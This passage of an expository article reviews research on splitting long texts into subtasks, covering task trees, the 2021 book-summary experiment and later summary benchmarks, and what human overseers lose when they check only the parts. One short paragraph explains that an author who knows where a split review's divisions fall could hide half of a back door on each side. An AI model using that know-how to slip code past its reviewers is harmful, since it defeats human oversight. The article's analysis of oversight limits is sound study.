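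Most of these losses are easy to prevent if the summarizer knows the question beforehand. The highest age in a trial is a single number, and recording whether a chapter contains an evacuation plan takes one bit. But the leaves of a task tree usually write their summaries before anyone knows which details will matter. Chu and Shen tested a simple version of this problem. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and another knew which entry was needed. When the second agent first asked for its entry, both Qwen models they tested answered all 100 cases correctly with messages of at most 64 tokens. When the first agent had to send what it could without knowing the question, the models answered 74 correctly.

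With a more compact code, the entire table fit into the same 64 tokens, and asking first no longer had an advantage. Few novels could be compressed that much. Models can also make mistakes when reading a longer message. Given a full table of 1,024 entries, the larger model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, even though the messages contained the answer in the three it got wrong. It answered all 25 correctly when it could reason for longer.

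Faint signs are easily lost even when the overseer knows what to look for. Suppose each of 200 files in a codebase contains an oddity that raises the odds of a back door by 5%, and that the oddities are independent given whether there is a back door. Together they multiply the odds by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. A reviewer told to report anything suspicious would reasonably report nothing. If every reviewer sent exact odds instead, as in the sensor example, whoever combines them could multiply them, but the reviewers would have to reliably tell a 5% increase from none.

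### Sensible steps with a wrong result

An agent that divides up its own work can lose sight of the whole in similar ways. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, give the example of an agent that has to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Four things can go wrong:

- To compare prices, the agent converts every contract to a monthly cost. The comparison no longer shows that one annual contract renews automatically next week.
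- While collecting usage data, it notices that automated accounts produce most of the activity, but passes on only the human logins. A heavily used tool then looks idle.
- It cancels a cheap, rarely used tool to meet the budget, which breaks a connection that another tool depends on.
- It builds a consistent list of spending from the finance workbook. Nothing in the list reveals the subscriptions that employees paid for on their own cards.

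These examples are constructed, but the paper also reports observed failures. One model had to plan a student's schedule using only second-year courses. It noted this rule and correctly identified a course that broke it. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it chose that course and stated that the plan met all the rules. In another task, a model read part of a library spreadsheet, saved 44 history books to a file and checked the file, but did not check whether it had read the whole catalogue.

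Only the library failure illustrates a property of the whole that no part shows. The course planner had the information it needed but made a mistake, which rechecking the plan could reveal. The 44-book file contains no errors, so an overseer who sees only that file cannot tell that books are missing.

Ritchie and colleagues drew their cases from 103 tasks that a model failed before extra training and passed afterwards, so the cases show that such failures happen but not how often. Training on 363 long office tasks raised the model's success rate from 10% to 27.5% on 40 similar tasks not used in training. Practice may therefore help a model keep track of the larger goal, although this was a single training run and the model may have improved in other ways too.

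### When parts can be treated separately

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) develops an older theory of when it is safe to look at parts on their own. Simon imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature within each room is almost even after a few hours, but the rooms may still differ greatly from one another. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

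Simon called such a system nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions between its parts are weaker than those within them, but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior. Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperature will change.

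In a task tree, the thermometer reading would be a short message that contains everything the next level needs, but only for that question. Someone who asks whether two cubicles in different rooms started at exactly the same temperature cannot find out from the room averages, just as Chu and Shen's agents could not tell from the probability reports whether the connectors matched.

Simon wrote that when a hierarchy is described in an outline, detailed information about how subparts of different parts relate "has no place in the outline and is likely to be lost". He also allowed for parts that connect to nearly everything, such as household consumption in an economy. A contract's definitions and a program's shared functions are similar, and a reviewer of any other part may need them.

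Nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but Simon argued that they are common in nature because complex things form much faster from stable sub-assemblies. In his parable of two watchmakers, each interruption makes the half-built unit fall apart, and the watchmaker who works without stable sub-assemblies takes about 4,000 times as long. He conceded that nearly decomposable systems may instead seem common because systems without a hierarchy of parts largely escape our observation and understanding. *Simon on complexity* (2013) argues that his account is significantly incomplete for social life because it leaves out later work on complex adaptive systems.

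Code is often easy to split because programmers divide it into modules with few connections. A detective novel is harder to split, since its plot relies on links between distant chapters. Even with modular code, reviewing each part separately is no safeguard against an author who wants reviewers to miss something, because an author who knows where the divisions fall can put half of a back door on each side of one.

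### What splitting loses and what it gains

Splitting a text can never add information about the answer. Tran and Kiela (2026) derive this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If *C* is the full context, *M* the messages made from it and *Y* the correct answer, then *M* cannot contain more information about *Y* than *C* does. Anyone with *C* could produce *M* and then do whatever the recipient of *M* would have done, so the best possible reader of *C* errs no more often than the best possible reader of *M*.

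Real models often use long contexts badly. A team of models can outperform a single model if the single model uses the full text poorly enough, or if the team gets more computation. Tran and Kiela found that, with equal reasoning budgets, single models were the best or indistinguishable from the best on questions that require several linked facts. The exception was the smallest budget, which left no room for useful reasoning.

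Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate the losses in a formula. They consider a system that cuts a text into chunks, has a worker model process each chunk and has a manager model merge the results. *S* is the score of an answer, above 0 and at most 1. Let *y*\* be the correct answer, *a*\* the best messages the workers could send in the prescribed form, and *â* the messages they do send. Let *h*\* be the best available way to merge and *h* the way the manager does it. Then

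*S*(*h*(*â*)) / *S*(*y*\*) = [*S*(*h*\*(*a*\*)) / *S*(*y*\*)] × [*S*(*h*(*a*\*)) / *S*(*h*\*(*a*\*))] × [*S*(*h*(*â*)) / *S*(*h*(*a*\*))]

The left side is the share of the ideal score that the system retains. The three ratios on the right are task, aggregation and model fidelity. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Ratio | What it compares | Example | Loss (−ln) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task fidelity | The best merge of the best messages with the correct answer | 0.80 / 1.00 = 0.80 | 0.22 |
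| Aggregation fidelity | The actual merge with the best merge, both given the best messages | 0.72 / 0.80 = 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Model fidelity | The actual messages with the best messages, both given to the actual merge | 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Whole system | The actual result with the correct answer | 0.54 / 1.00 = 0.54 | 0.62 |

The ratios multiply, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the losses in the last column add up exactly. The plain shortfalls of 20%, 10% and 25% add up to 55%, but the system falls short by only 46%. Adding shortfalls is a good approximation only when all three ratios are close to 1.

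If a task depends on a property of the whole that no part shows, its task fidelity is below 1. Changing the form of the messages can raise it, but using better workers or a better manager cannot. However, Xu and colleagues define *h*\* as the best merge within a given class of models, so task fidelity can also be low when every model in the class is weak, even if the messages contain the answer.

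The identity holds for any four scores because the intermediate ones cancel. It is useful for deciding what to repair, but that would require measuring the ratios. Xu and colleagues say they cannot observe these ratios directly because nobody has the best possible messages for a real text. They instead infer which loss dominates from how the scores change with chunk size.

They distinguish three regimes. When all losses are small, as in looking up one entry in a list, splitting makes little difference. When task loss dominates, which they call the silo effect, a split system stays below the best achievable score however good its models are. Splitting helps most when a single model loses track of the long text, which they call brain fog.

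### Whether splitting wins beyond some length

The paper includes a proposition that splitting always gives a smaller loss than using a single strong model once the text is long enough. It assumes that the single model's loss grows faster than linearly with the length *T* of the text, and that the split system's loss per chunk stays below some constant. The number of chunks is proportional to *T*, so the workers' total loss grows at most linearly. The proof assumes the same of the task and aggregation losses. The ratio of the single model's loss to the split system's therefore grows without limit, and exceeds 1 beyond some length *T*₀.

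The paper's measurements give mixed support to the assumption about the single model. The table shows how accurately models that read the entire input look up the value for a key and find, for example, the third-largest number in a long list.

| Input length in tokens | Lookup: GPT-4o | Lookup: GPT-4o mini | Lookup: Llama 3.1 70B | Numbers: GPT-4o | Numbers: GPT-4o mini | Numbers: Llama 3.1 70B |
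|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 64,000 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 128,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

On the lookup task, GPT-4o mini's logarithmic loss more than tripled when the length doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose twentyfold. GPT-4o made no errors at any length, so splitting the task could not improve its accuracy.

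All these models date from 2024, and the decline depends heavily on the model. GPT-4 Turbo, a predecessor of GPT-4o, scored only 0.77 on the longest lookup task. Finding *T*₀ for a current model with a million-token window would require a new measurement.

The assumption cannot hold at every length for some tasks. On a question with four options, a model can keep its loss from exceeding ln 4, or about 1.4, at any text length by giving each option a probability of one quarter.

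The split system may also overtake the single model only when both perform badly. Suppose that with *n* chunks the single model's loss is *n*²/100 and the split system's is *n*/5. The split system does better only beyond 20 chunks, the point at which both have a loss of 4 and retain less than 2% of the ideal score. With other constants, the crossover comes while both still work well. The proposition does not establish which case to expect.

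In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) use measurable quantities to compare a single agent with a split system on a chain of steps that must all succeed. The single agent becomes less reliable as it accumulates context. The split system starts a fresh agent at intervals, but loses a fixed amount of reliability at each handoff because a summary leaves things out. If accuracy does not fall as context grows, splitting is never more reliable, however long the chain. If accuracy falls and then levels off, splitting is more reliable on long enough chains only when a fresh agent can avoid more loss over its run than one handoff causes.

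If a step's loss instead rises by λ for every token of context, and each agent does one step, splitting the task gives a lower total loss once the number of steps exceeds 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*). Here *h* is the loss from each handoff, *s* the length of the summary in tokens and *k* the number of tokens each step adds. In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger with 400 tokens per transaction and summaries of 300 tokens. If λ is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02, or about a 2% chance of failure per handoff, splitting gives a lower loss for ledgers of 22 or more transactions. On a long ledger, though, the loss is lower still if each agent handles several transactions before handing over, and the best number is about √(2*h*/(λ*k*)), or four to five.

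They then tested the approach on a ledger task with one model. From separate measurements of context decline and handoff losses, they predicted that splitting the task would start to outperform leaving it whole at 10 steps. Splitting did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, the lengths they ran, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the proposition, although they did not test the crossover itself.

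A human overseer with time to read only three of the water report's twelve pages, however, cannot choose to read all twelve. For that person, how faithfully the split preserves the task matters more than where the crossover lies.

### Six tasks, split and whole

Xu and colleagues compared reading a text whole with reading it in chunks on six tasks: lookup, numbers, open questions about long texts, four-option questions about long texts, summarising a text, and naming a character whose name the researchers had masked in a script. For inputs of 128,000 tokens, this table compares the score for reading the whole text with the best score from chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

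| Task and measure | GPT-4o mini, whole | GPT-4o mini, best split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole | Llama 3.1 70B, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup (accuracy) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Numbers (accuracy) | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Open questions (F1, overlap with the right answer) | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Four-option questions (accuracy) | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Summary (ROUGE, words shared with a reference summary) | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
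| Masked character (accuracy) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Splitting helped on five of the six tasks, often by a lot. On the numbers task, both of these weaker models did better with chunks than GPT-4o did with the whole list (0.33). Choosing the best chunk size after seeing the results makes splitting look somewhat better than it is, but on the open questions and the summaries, testing each size on five documents was usually enough to find one that did about as well. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 72B, had to split because it could read only 32,000 tokens at once, and it scored 0.54 on the four-option questions.

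The gain on summaries is the least informative for supervision. ROUGE scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary, so a summary can score well and still miss a contradiction between two chapters.

The numbers task illustrates the same point as the earlier example with nine numbers. A planner model rewrote each task as instructions for the workers and the manager. To find the second-smallest number in the list, it told every worker to return the two smallest numbers in its chunk. The planner's instructions clearly beat simple ones that had each worker solve the task for its own chunk. Xu and colleagues count this improvement as a reduction in aggregation loss. By their own definitions, at least part of it is a reduction in task loss, because the new instructions changed what the messages contained, and no manager could have recovered the answer from only the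 second-smallest number of each chunk.

A planner can also do harm. For one four-option question, its published instructions have each worker focus on details relevant to a single option, which could lead the worker to discard evidence about the other three.

The masked character task is the paper's only example of the silo effect. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens and 0.17 with chunks of 64,000, which fits the idea that small chunks break up the conversations that reveal who the character is. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference on this task. But both models also did badly when given the whole script, so the task may have been too hard for them. A convincing demonstration would need a model that succeeds with the whole text but fails with the parts. The workers might also have done better if they had been told to report everything about the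 masked speaker's relationships.

*Lost in Decomposition* (2026) provides broader support for the silo effect. It found that methods that split long texts did worse on documents whose passages depend strongly on one another. It proposes estimating this dependence for each document to decide whether to split it.

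## The 2021 book summary experiment

In September 2021, OpenAI announced an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used people's judgements to train a model to summarise books that those people had not read. OpenAI called it "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques", meaning methods for making models act as people intend. In earlier work, Christiano and colleagues had replaced the human with an algorithm, and Ought had trained no model. Wu and colleagues chose narrative fiction because they believed it was the hardest kind of book to summarise. Novels are also hard to split. The model was a version of GPT-3, which is far weaker than current models, so the sources of its mistakes matter more today than its scores.

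### From 200 summaries to one

A fixed algorithm cut each book into sections, at chapter breaks or blank lines where it could. The model summarised each section. The algorithm then joined 10 to 13 of these summaries end to end as the text for the next summary, and continued in the same way until only one was left. An average book produced roughly this tree:

| Height | Subtasks | What the model summarised | Longest summary allowed |
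|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

The paper does not give the number of subtasks at height 2, but 20 summaries in sets of up to eight make three groups. A book of this size has about 120,000 tokens, over 300 times the length of the longest final summary allowed. Shorter texts needed smaller trees. The model turned the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* into 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then into seven totaling 692 words, and finally into one of 116 words, according to *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

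A section from the middle of a novel can be hard to understand alone, so the model also received earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as fitted in its 2,048-token window. A leaf section and its summary took up about 730 tokens, leaving room for about ten full-length earlier summaries. These covered about 6,000 tokens of the book, or a twentieth of its length. At height 1 the inputs were longer, and when the summaries were full length, only one to three earlier ones fitted. Wu and colleagues also tried supplying earlier passages of the book instead of summaries, but this worked less well because the window could not hold enough of them.

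Giving the model earlier summaries also meant that an error in one leaf summary could mislead it about the sections that followed.

### Training on single subtasks

The researchers hired labellers, who first wrote summaries for individual subtasks that the model learned to imitate. The labellers then compared pairs of the model's own summaries of the same input and chose the better one. The researchers used these choices to build a reward model for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and they penalised the summarising model for drifting too far from the version trained by imitation. The same model wrote the summaries at every height of the task tree.

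The model was trained on each subtask separately. Its reward for a summary did not depend on how useful that summary was further up the tree. If a leaf summary preserved a clue that mattered twenty chapters later, the model got no credit for that benefit.

The first subtree consists of the first height-1 summary and the 10 to 13 leaves below it. Training began with those leaves, then covered the whole subtree, and finally the full tree. Wu and colleagues chose this order because merging summaries is only worth practising once the summaries being merged are passable. They moved to the next stage when the model seemed good enough at the current one.

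Splitting the task saved a great deal of labour. A labeller took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as one subtask took. In the time needed for 100,000 demonstrations and comparisons of subtasks, labellers could have summarised at most 2,000 books. Comparisons were the quickest data to collect. On the leaves, writing a summary took about 6.5 minutes including the reading, while one comparison took about 1.8 minutes because labellers usually made three after reading a section once.

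### Inputs that change with the model

The researchers trained the model to merge lower-level summaries written by the best model they had at the time. Training then changed the model, so it wrote different lower-level summaries from the ones it had learned to merge. Wu and colleagues call this auto-induced distributional shift. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term for changes in an algorithm's input data caused by its own predictions or behaviour. In the paper's example, a system that recommends online content changes the mix of people who use it.

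The shift is worse later in the book and especially higher in the tree, where the model depends more on its own earlier output. It can happen even when the leaf summaries improve, because the better summaries may differ in style or detail from those the model saw in training.

Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure how much harm the shift did, but they noticed that further training on the leaves generally led to better-rated summaries at height 1. The benefit of better inputs may have outweighed the harm from their unfamiliarity. The same model both wrote the leaf summaries and merged them, so the extra training may also have made it better at merging.

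### Verdicts from people who had read the books

For the main test, the researchers used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Each version of the model summarised every book three times, with different boundaries between sections, and moving these boundaries alone changed the summaries considerably. The labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better.

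Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary. With three summaries for each of 40 books, that is about six summaries. Over 15% received a 5. On average, the model's summaries were still far worse than the human ones.

The scores were nevertheless good for 2021. On BookSum, an existing collection of books with reference summaries, the model beat earlier systems by 3 to 4 points on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation alone. Labellers gave a 1 to the large imitation-trained model's summary of the novel *Dear Edward*, which repeats a single sentence about a boy's fame over and over, and a 6 to a summary by a model trained with reinforcement learning.

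### Signs that errors compounded

The readers rated the finished summaries well below labellers' ratings of any of the separate subtasks. Wu and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the finished summary reflects the errors from every level. The last merge is one of those subtasks, and its output is the book summary, so people who compared this kind of text with the summaries it was merged from rated it higher than people who had read the book did.

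The gap in ratings does not establish that each mistake led to more. In the equation *e*(*h* + 1) = *s* · *e*(*h*) + *c*, a labeller who sees only the inputs to a merge can judge only *c*, the new mistakes, while a reader of the book can judge all of *e*(*h* + 1). The reader should therefore find more wrong with a merge whenever any old mistakes survive, even if *s* is well below 1. The same gap would appear if the summaries contained no false statements but had left out something important. The ratings do show that checking each step separately made the result look better than it was.

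Individual summaries contain the kind of mistakes that would be expected to spread. In the novel *In an Instant*, a girl called Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost, among them her best friend Maureen. In one of the model's summaries, the crash kills "Mo", evidently Maureen, but two paragraphs later she notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. The same summary makes Finn's brother Oz the brother of another character, Vance. Its accuracy rating was 1.5. The finished text alone is not enough to tell whether a leaf or a merge first confused Finn with Maureen, but the summary produced by the last step contained the contradiction.

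Confusion between characters was also near the top of the labellers' complaints, which the paper lists roughly in order of frequency and severity. The model assigned actions to the wrong people, got relationships wrong and sometimes gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or even of the author. Wu and colleagues blame unclear pronouns and long dialogues, and think joining summaries probably made the confusion worse.

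Errors in the input summaries also affected the labellers, who agreed with one another less when they found those summaries less coherent. When labellers cannot tell which of two summaries better describes a muddled input, the reward model learns little from their choices. The training signal was therefore weakest where the inputs were worst, and input quality declined toward the top of the tree.

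### A model that got worse with more training

Models trained on only the first subtree summarised whole books about as well as models trained on the full tree, even though only the full-tree models had practised merges above height 1, which should have helped them. On BookSum, the large first-subtree model scored 43.2 on one version of ROUGE and the large full-tree model 41.5, while the full-tree model was slightly ahead on a measure of similar meaning. The last large full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before, although it had more training data. The researchers had seen this in the subtask ratings before the final test, and used the earlier model for most other results.

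Wu and colleagues offer several explanations for the disappointing results of full-tree training:

- They did little tuning of the training settings for the large models, because each run was expensive.
- Poor input summaries made the comparisons at higher levels noisy, so moving up the tree too early may have weakened the training signal.
- Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up the vast majority of a real tree. The best full-tree model did do worse at lower heights than the best first-subtree model, and better at higher ones.

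These explanations mostly do not account for the last model's decline. Its ratings were worse at every height of the tree, while too little practice on leaves could explain a loss only at the bottom. The researchers checked the imitation-trained model and the reward model, and neither had become much worse on lower-level tasks. They had no good hypothesis and could not rule out a bug in the training code or random variation between runs.

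Only the noisy comparisons involve errors passing up the tree, so this result is poor evidence that compounding errors made training fail. It is more encouraging about what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization. A model trained on only one kind of merge did the later merges about as well as a model trained on them, though neither did well by human standards.

### Judging summaries against other summaries

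Labellers were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, which was a section of the book for a leaf and the summaries from the level below for a merge. They were to ignore whether those lower-level summaries were true.

Suppose the experiment had used the water report from the earlier example, and a leaf summary had given the flow rate as 40 litres per second instead of 400. The labeller checking that leaf would have the page and could catch the mistake, but the labeller checking the next merge would have only the summary with the wrong figure. That second labeller would accept 40 as accurate and, if the model wrote 400, mark it as a mistake.

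The rule therefore rewarded the model for preserving old errors whenever they looked plausible, which pushes *s* toward 1 in the simple model. But labellers also rated coherence, so they could mark down a summary in which a dead character attends a wedding. The guidelines also allowed summaries to express doubt, with a word such as "maybe" in square brackets. Both of these checks depend on something in the input looking odd.

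Wu and colleagues discuss an alternative in an appendix, in which the task at every level would have been to summarise the corresponding part of the book. The lower summaries would have served only as an aid, and the labeller or model could have returned to the original text when necessary. The reward at the top would then have measured how well the summary covered the book, which was what the researchers wanted. They thought this might have reduced the accumulation of errors, especially with a model that could also answer questions about the text. They decided against it because the models could not take in enough text, and because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

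Even this version would have left some mistakes in place. In the appendix's description, labellers would consult the source when their inputs were contradictory or confusing. A flow rate of 40 litres per second is neither, so a busy labeller would have no reason to check it.

A reader who already doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it down the tree to the section it came from and find the step that went wrong. An omission is harder to trace because the final summary contains no statement to start from.

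OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) listed the book model as an example of AI that helps people evaluate other AI, because it can write chapter summaries for someone who has not read the book. Such help saves time, but the experiment did not test whether it leads people to the verdict they would reach after reading the book. The labellers who worked from summaries were judging something different from what the readers judged. The 2022 post warns that this kind of assistance can amplify even subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant.

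### Signs of lost context

The clearest example of lost context comes from *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage, and its summary described a request for "her hand in marriage". A labeller given only that passage could easily have made the same mistake, so checking the leaf would not reliably have caught it. A section long enough to include the whole chapter would have prevented it.

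There is a similar error in OpenAI's sample summary of *Romeo and Juliet*, in which Romeo buys poison to kill Juliet at her grave. In the play he means to kill himself. When he addresses the poison, he says only that he must use it at Juliet's grave, so a reader who saw only those lines could think he meant to kill either her or himself.

Wu and colleagues also expect trouble with clues in mysteries and with love or resentment that builds up through many minor incidents, but they give no example of a summary with either problem. The labellers' guidelines made both losses more likely because they generally penalised summaries for including small details. That is sensible for a single section, but it teaches the model to drop details that matter only later in the book, such as a murderer's left-handedness.

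Labellers reported that a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency, one of the strangest omissions. Yet the model's best-rated summary of the book begins with his victory in 2008, so splitting the book did not make this fact unrecoverable. The fact is not strictly a property of the whole book, and the model failed to select it in the other summary.

The most general complaint, and the hardest to interpret, is that many summaries read like lists of events and gave little sense of what the book was about. The labellers found that the model rarely drew a long chain of events together or judged a character's state of mind. The cause could be lost context, because a theme may not be visible in any one section, or it could be weak writing. Wu and colleagues thought that more reinforcement learning at the top of the tree might in theory have fixed the writing.

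The model's summaries of non-fiction tended to be rated higher than its summaries of fiction. The six non-fiction books in the test ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th out of 40 by average summary rating. Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, the only book that the labellers considered to have no narrative, came second. This may be because chapters of non-fiction depend on each other less than chapters of a novel do. But six books are a small sample, and non-fiction often states its main points outright, which would make it easier for a weak model to summarise even without splitting.

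A separate test measured how much information the last merge discarded. The researchers gave a question-answering model summaries in place of the full book or film script. Its answers scored 21.0 on a version of ROUGE when it used the summaries that went into the last merge, and 18.5 when it used only the final summary. A shorter text naturally contains answers to fewer questions, so this loss does not mean that the merge made mistakes. In a small trial, repeating the whole procedure with the question provided led to more correct answers.

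### A weak model, a small window or the splitting itself

At least three things could explain why the model's summaries fell short of human ones: the model was weak, its window was small, and the task was split. Of these, the experiment varied only the model. The version with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) did better than the one with 6 billion, although both used the same kind of tree and the same window. On BookSum, the larger full-tree version scored 41.5 and the smaller one 36.8. Part of the shortfall was therefore due to the model, but the experiment did not test how much would remain with a perfect model.

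The effects of the model's limited context window are harder to separate from the effects of splitting the book. The window ruled out long passages at the bottom of the tree, limited how much earlier context the model could see, and contributed to the decision to judge each merged summary only against the summaries it combined. With a larger window, Wu and colleagues could have kept the tree but given the model a whole chapter at a time, which might have prevented the mistake about the dance.

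The experiment did not include a comparison with a model that read each book whole. None of the models could, and the researchers also thought that learning the task this way would have been much harder. Four years later, Xu and colleagues could compare split and whole reading because their models accepted 128,000 tokens. A reader's low rating in 2021 could reflect any of the three losses that Xu and colleagues distinguish: limits on the messages, a bad merge, or bad messages from the level below.

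The model sometimes drew on what it had learned before the experiment instead of on the text. Its summary of *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes*, a prequel to the *Hunger Games* novels, mentioned characters from the original trilogy who do not appear in the prequel. When the researchers gave it a *Harry Potter* book with many of the names changed, it still identified "you-know-who" as Voldemort. Such knowledge can produce false statements that did not come from any message. It can also fill gaps left by the splitting, which makes the loss of context look smaller than it was.

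Having people write every summary in the tree would have helped separate the effects of splitting the task from those of using a weak model. If careful writers had kept to the same sections and length limits, and readers had still rated their final summaries far below ordinary human ones, the splitting would have been mostly at fault, whereas close ratings would have pointed to the model as the main problem. Labellers did combine some human-written summaries, but the paper reports no ratings of whole books summarised this way. Wu and colleagues noted that people could have built the trees instead of the model, but judged this prohibitively expensive.

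## Later experiments on summarising long texts

By 2023, general-purpose models could summarise a book without special training, so researchers could vary the model and the splitting method separately. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared hierarchical merging, the tree of summaries that Wu and colleagues had used, with incremental updating. In incremental updating, a model reads the sections of a book in order and revises one running summary after each, shortening it when it gets too long.

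A model that merges may summarise chapter 30 without any account of the earlier chapters, while a model that updates has at least a short one. But updating rewrites early material far more often. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about combining search results. The number of rewrites grows in proportion to the number of passages when a model merges them one after another, but only logarithmically when it merges them in a tree. The books that Chang and colleagues used averaged 190,000 tokens, or 47 sections of 4,096 tokens. Updating revises the opening of such a book as many as 46 times, whereas merging ten summaries at a time rewrites it twice.

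### Merging against updating

Chang and colleagues chose 100 books published within the previous year, so the models were unlikely to have seen summaries of them. GPT-4 summarised each book by both methods. Four proofreaders read the summaries without the books, marked each passage that confused them and wrote down what they wanted to know. They marked 353 passages in the merged summaries and 840 in the updated ones. In a later check, the same four people judged marks on summaries of books they had not worked on before, and accepted about 80% of the marks.

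The researchers sorted the marks into eight kinds of coherence error. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Kind of error | What confused the reader | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without enough explanation | 3.71 | 7.30 |
| Event omission | An event appears without key details | 2.27 | 4.25 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 1.21 | 2.75 |
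| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or perspective | 1.56 | 2.23 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 1.18 | 2.12 |
| Salience | A detail has no bearing on the plot | 1.03 | 1.42 |
| Inconsistency | Two statements contradict each other | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Language | The wording is ungrammatical or ambiguous | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The three kinds of omission make up more than half the errors under both methods. Merging had a lower rate of every kind of error except inconsistency. But the published totals imply only about 29 inconsistencies in the merged summaries and 37 in the longer updated ones, too few to establish that the inconsistency rates differ.

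To test more models, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for the same eight kinds of error and scored each summary by the percentage of its sentences without an error. With sections of 2,048 tokens, merging scored higher than updating for GPT-4 (89.1 to 82.5), GPT-3.5 Turbo (84.2 to 67.0) and Claude 2 (91.1 to 78.6). Claude 2 could also read sections of 88,000 tokens, and with those the two methods scored about the same (90.3 for merging and 90.9 for updating). Updating an average book's summary takes 92 revisions with the short sections and two with the long ones, so the result fits the idea that each revision damages the summary. Chang and colleagues also blame the updating instructions, which are more complicated because the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise.

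When the four proofreaders compared pairs of summaries, they preferred the more coherent merged summary overall by only 54% to 44%. They preferred its structure by 59% to 35%, but found the updated summary more detailed 83% of the time and the merged one 11%.

### Coherent summaries that are wrong

A summary is coherent if it makes sense on its own, and faithful if the source supports what it says. Judging faithfulness requires the source, and Chang and colleagues did not measure it, but one of their examples shows that a summary can be coherent but unfaithful. In their summaries of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*, Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of the character Hari, while GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another. A proofreader without the book could catch GPT-4's contradiction but would have no reason to question Claude 2's answer, which was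 less accurate.

Merging can cause the same problem. If two lower summaries disagree about Hari's mother, repeating both versions makes the merged summary incoherent. The model can make it coherent by picking one version, but that version may be wrong. Coherence can therefore rise while faithfulness falls, and rewarding coherence alone would train the model to hide disagreements.

Leaving things out can also raise the coherence score, because omitting a character avoids the error of introducing them without explanation. When given long sections, Claude 2 left out the entire story of the novel's first generation and concentrated on the end, yet this set-up was among the most coherent in the study.

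Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) measured the faithfulness of book summaries in *FABLES*. To avoid paying people to read novels, they recruited 14 readers who had already finished one or more books published in 2023 or 2024. Five models summarised 26 of these books by hierarchical merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 separate claims. The readers judged each claim with the book at hand, which took about 11 hours per book, and commented on each summary as a whole.

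| Model | Tokens read at a time | Claims faithful | Claims unfaithful | Summaries criticised for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 2% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 11% | 65% |

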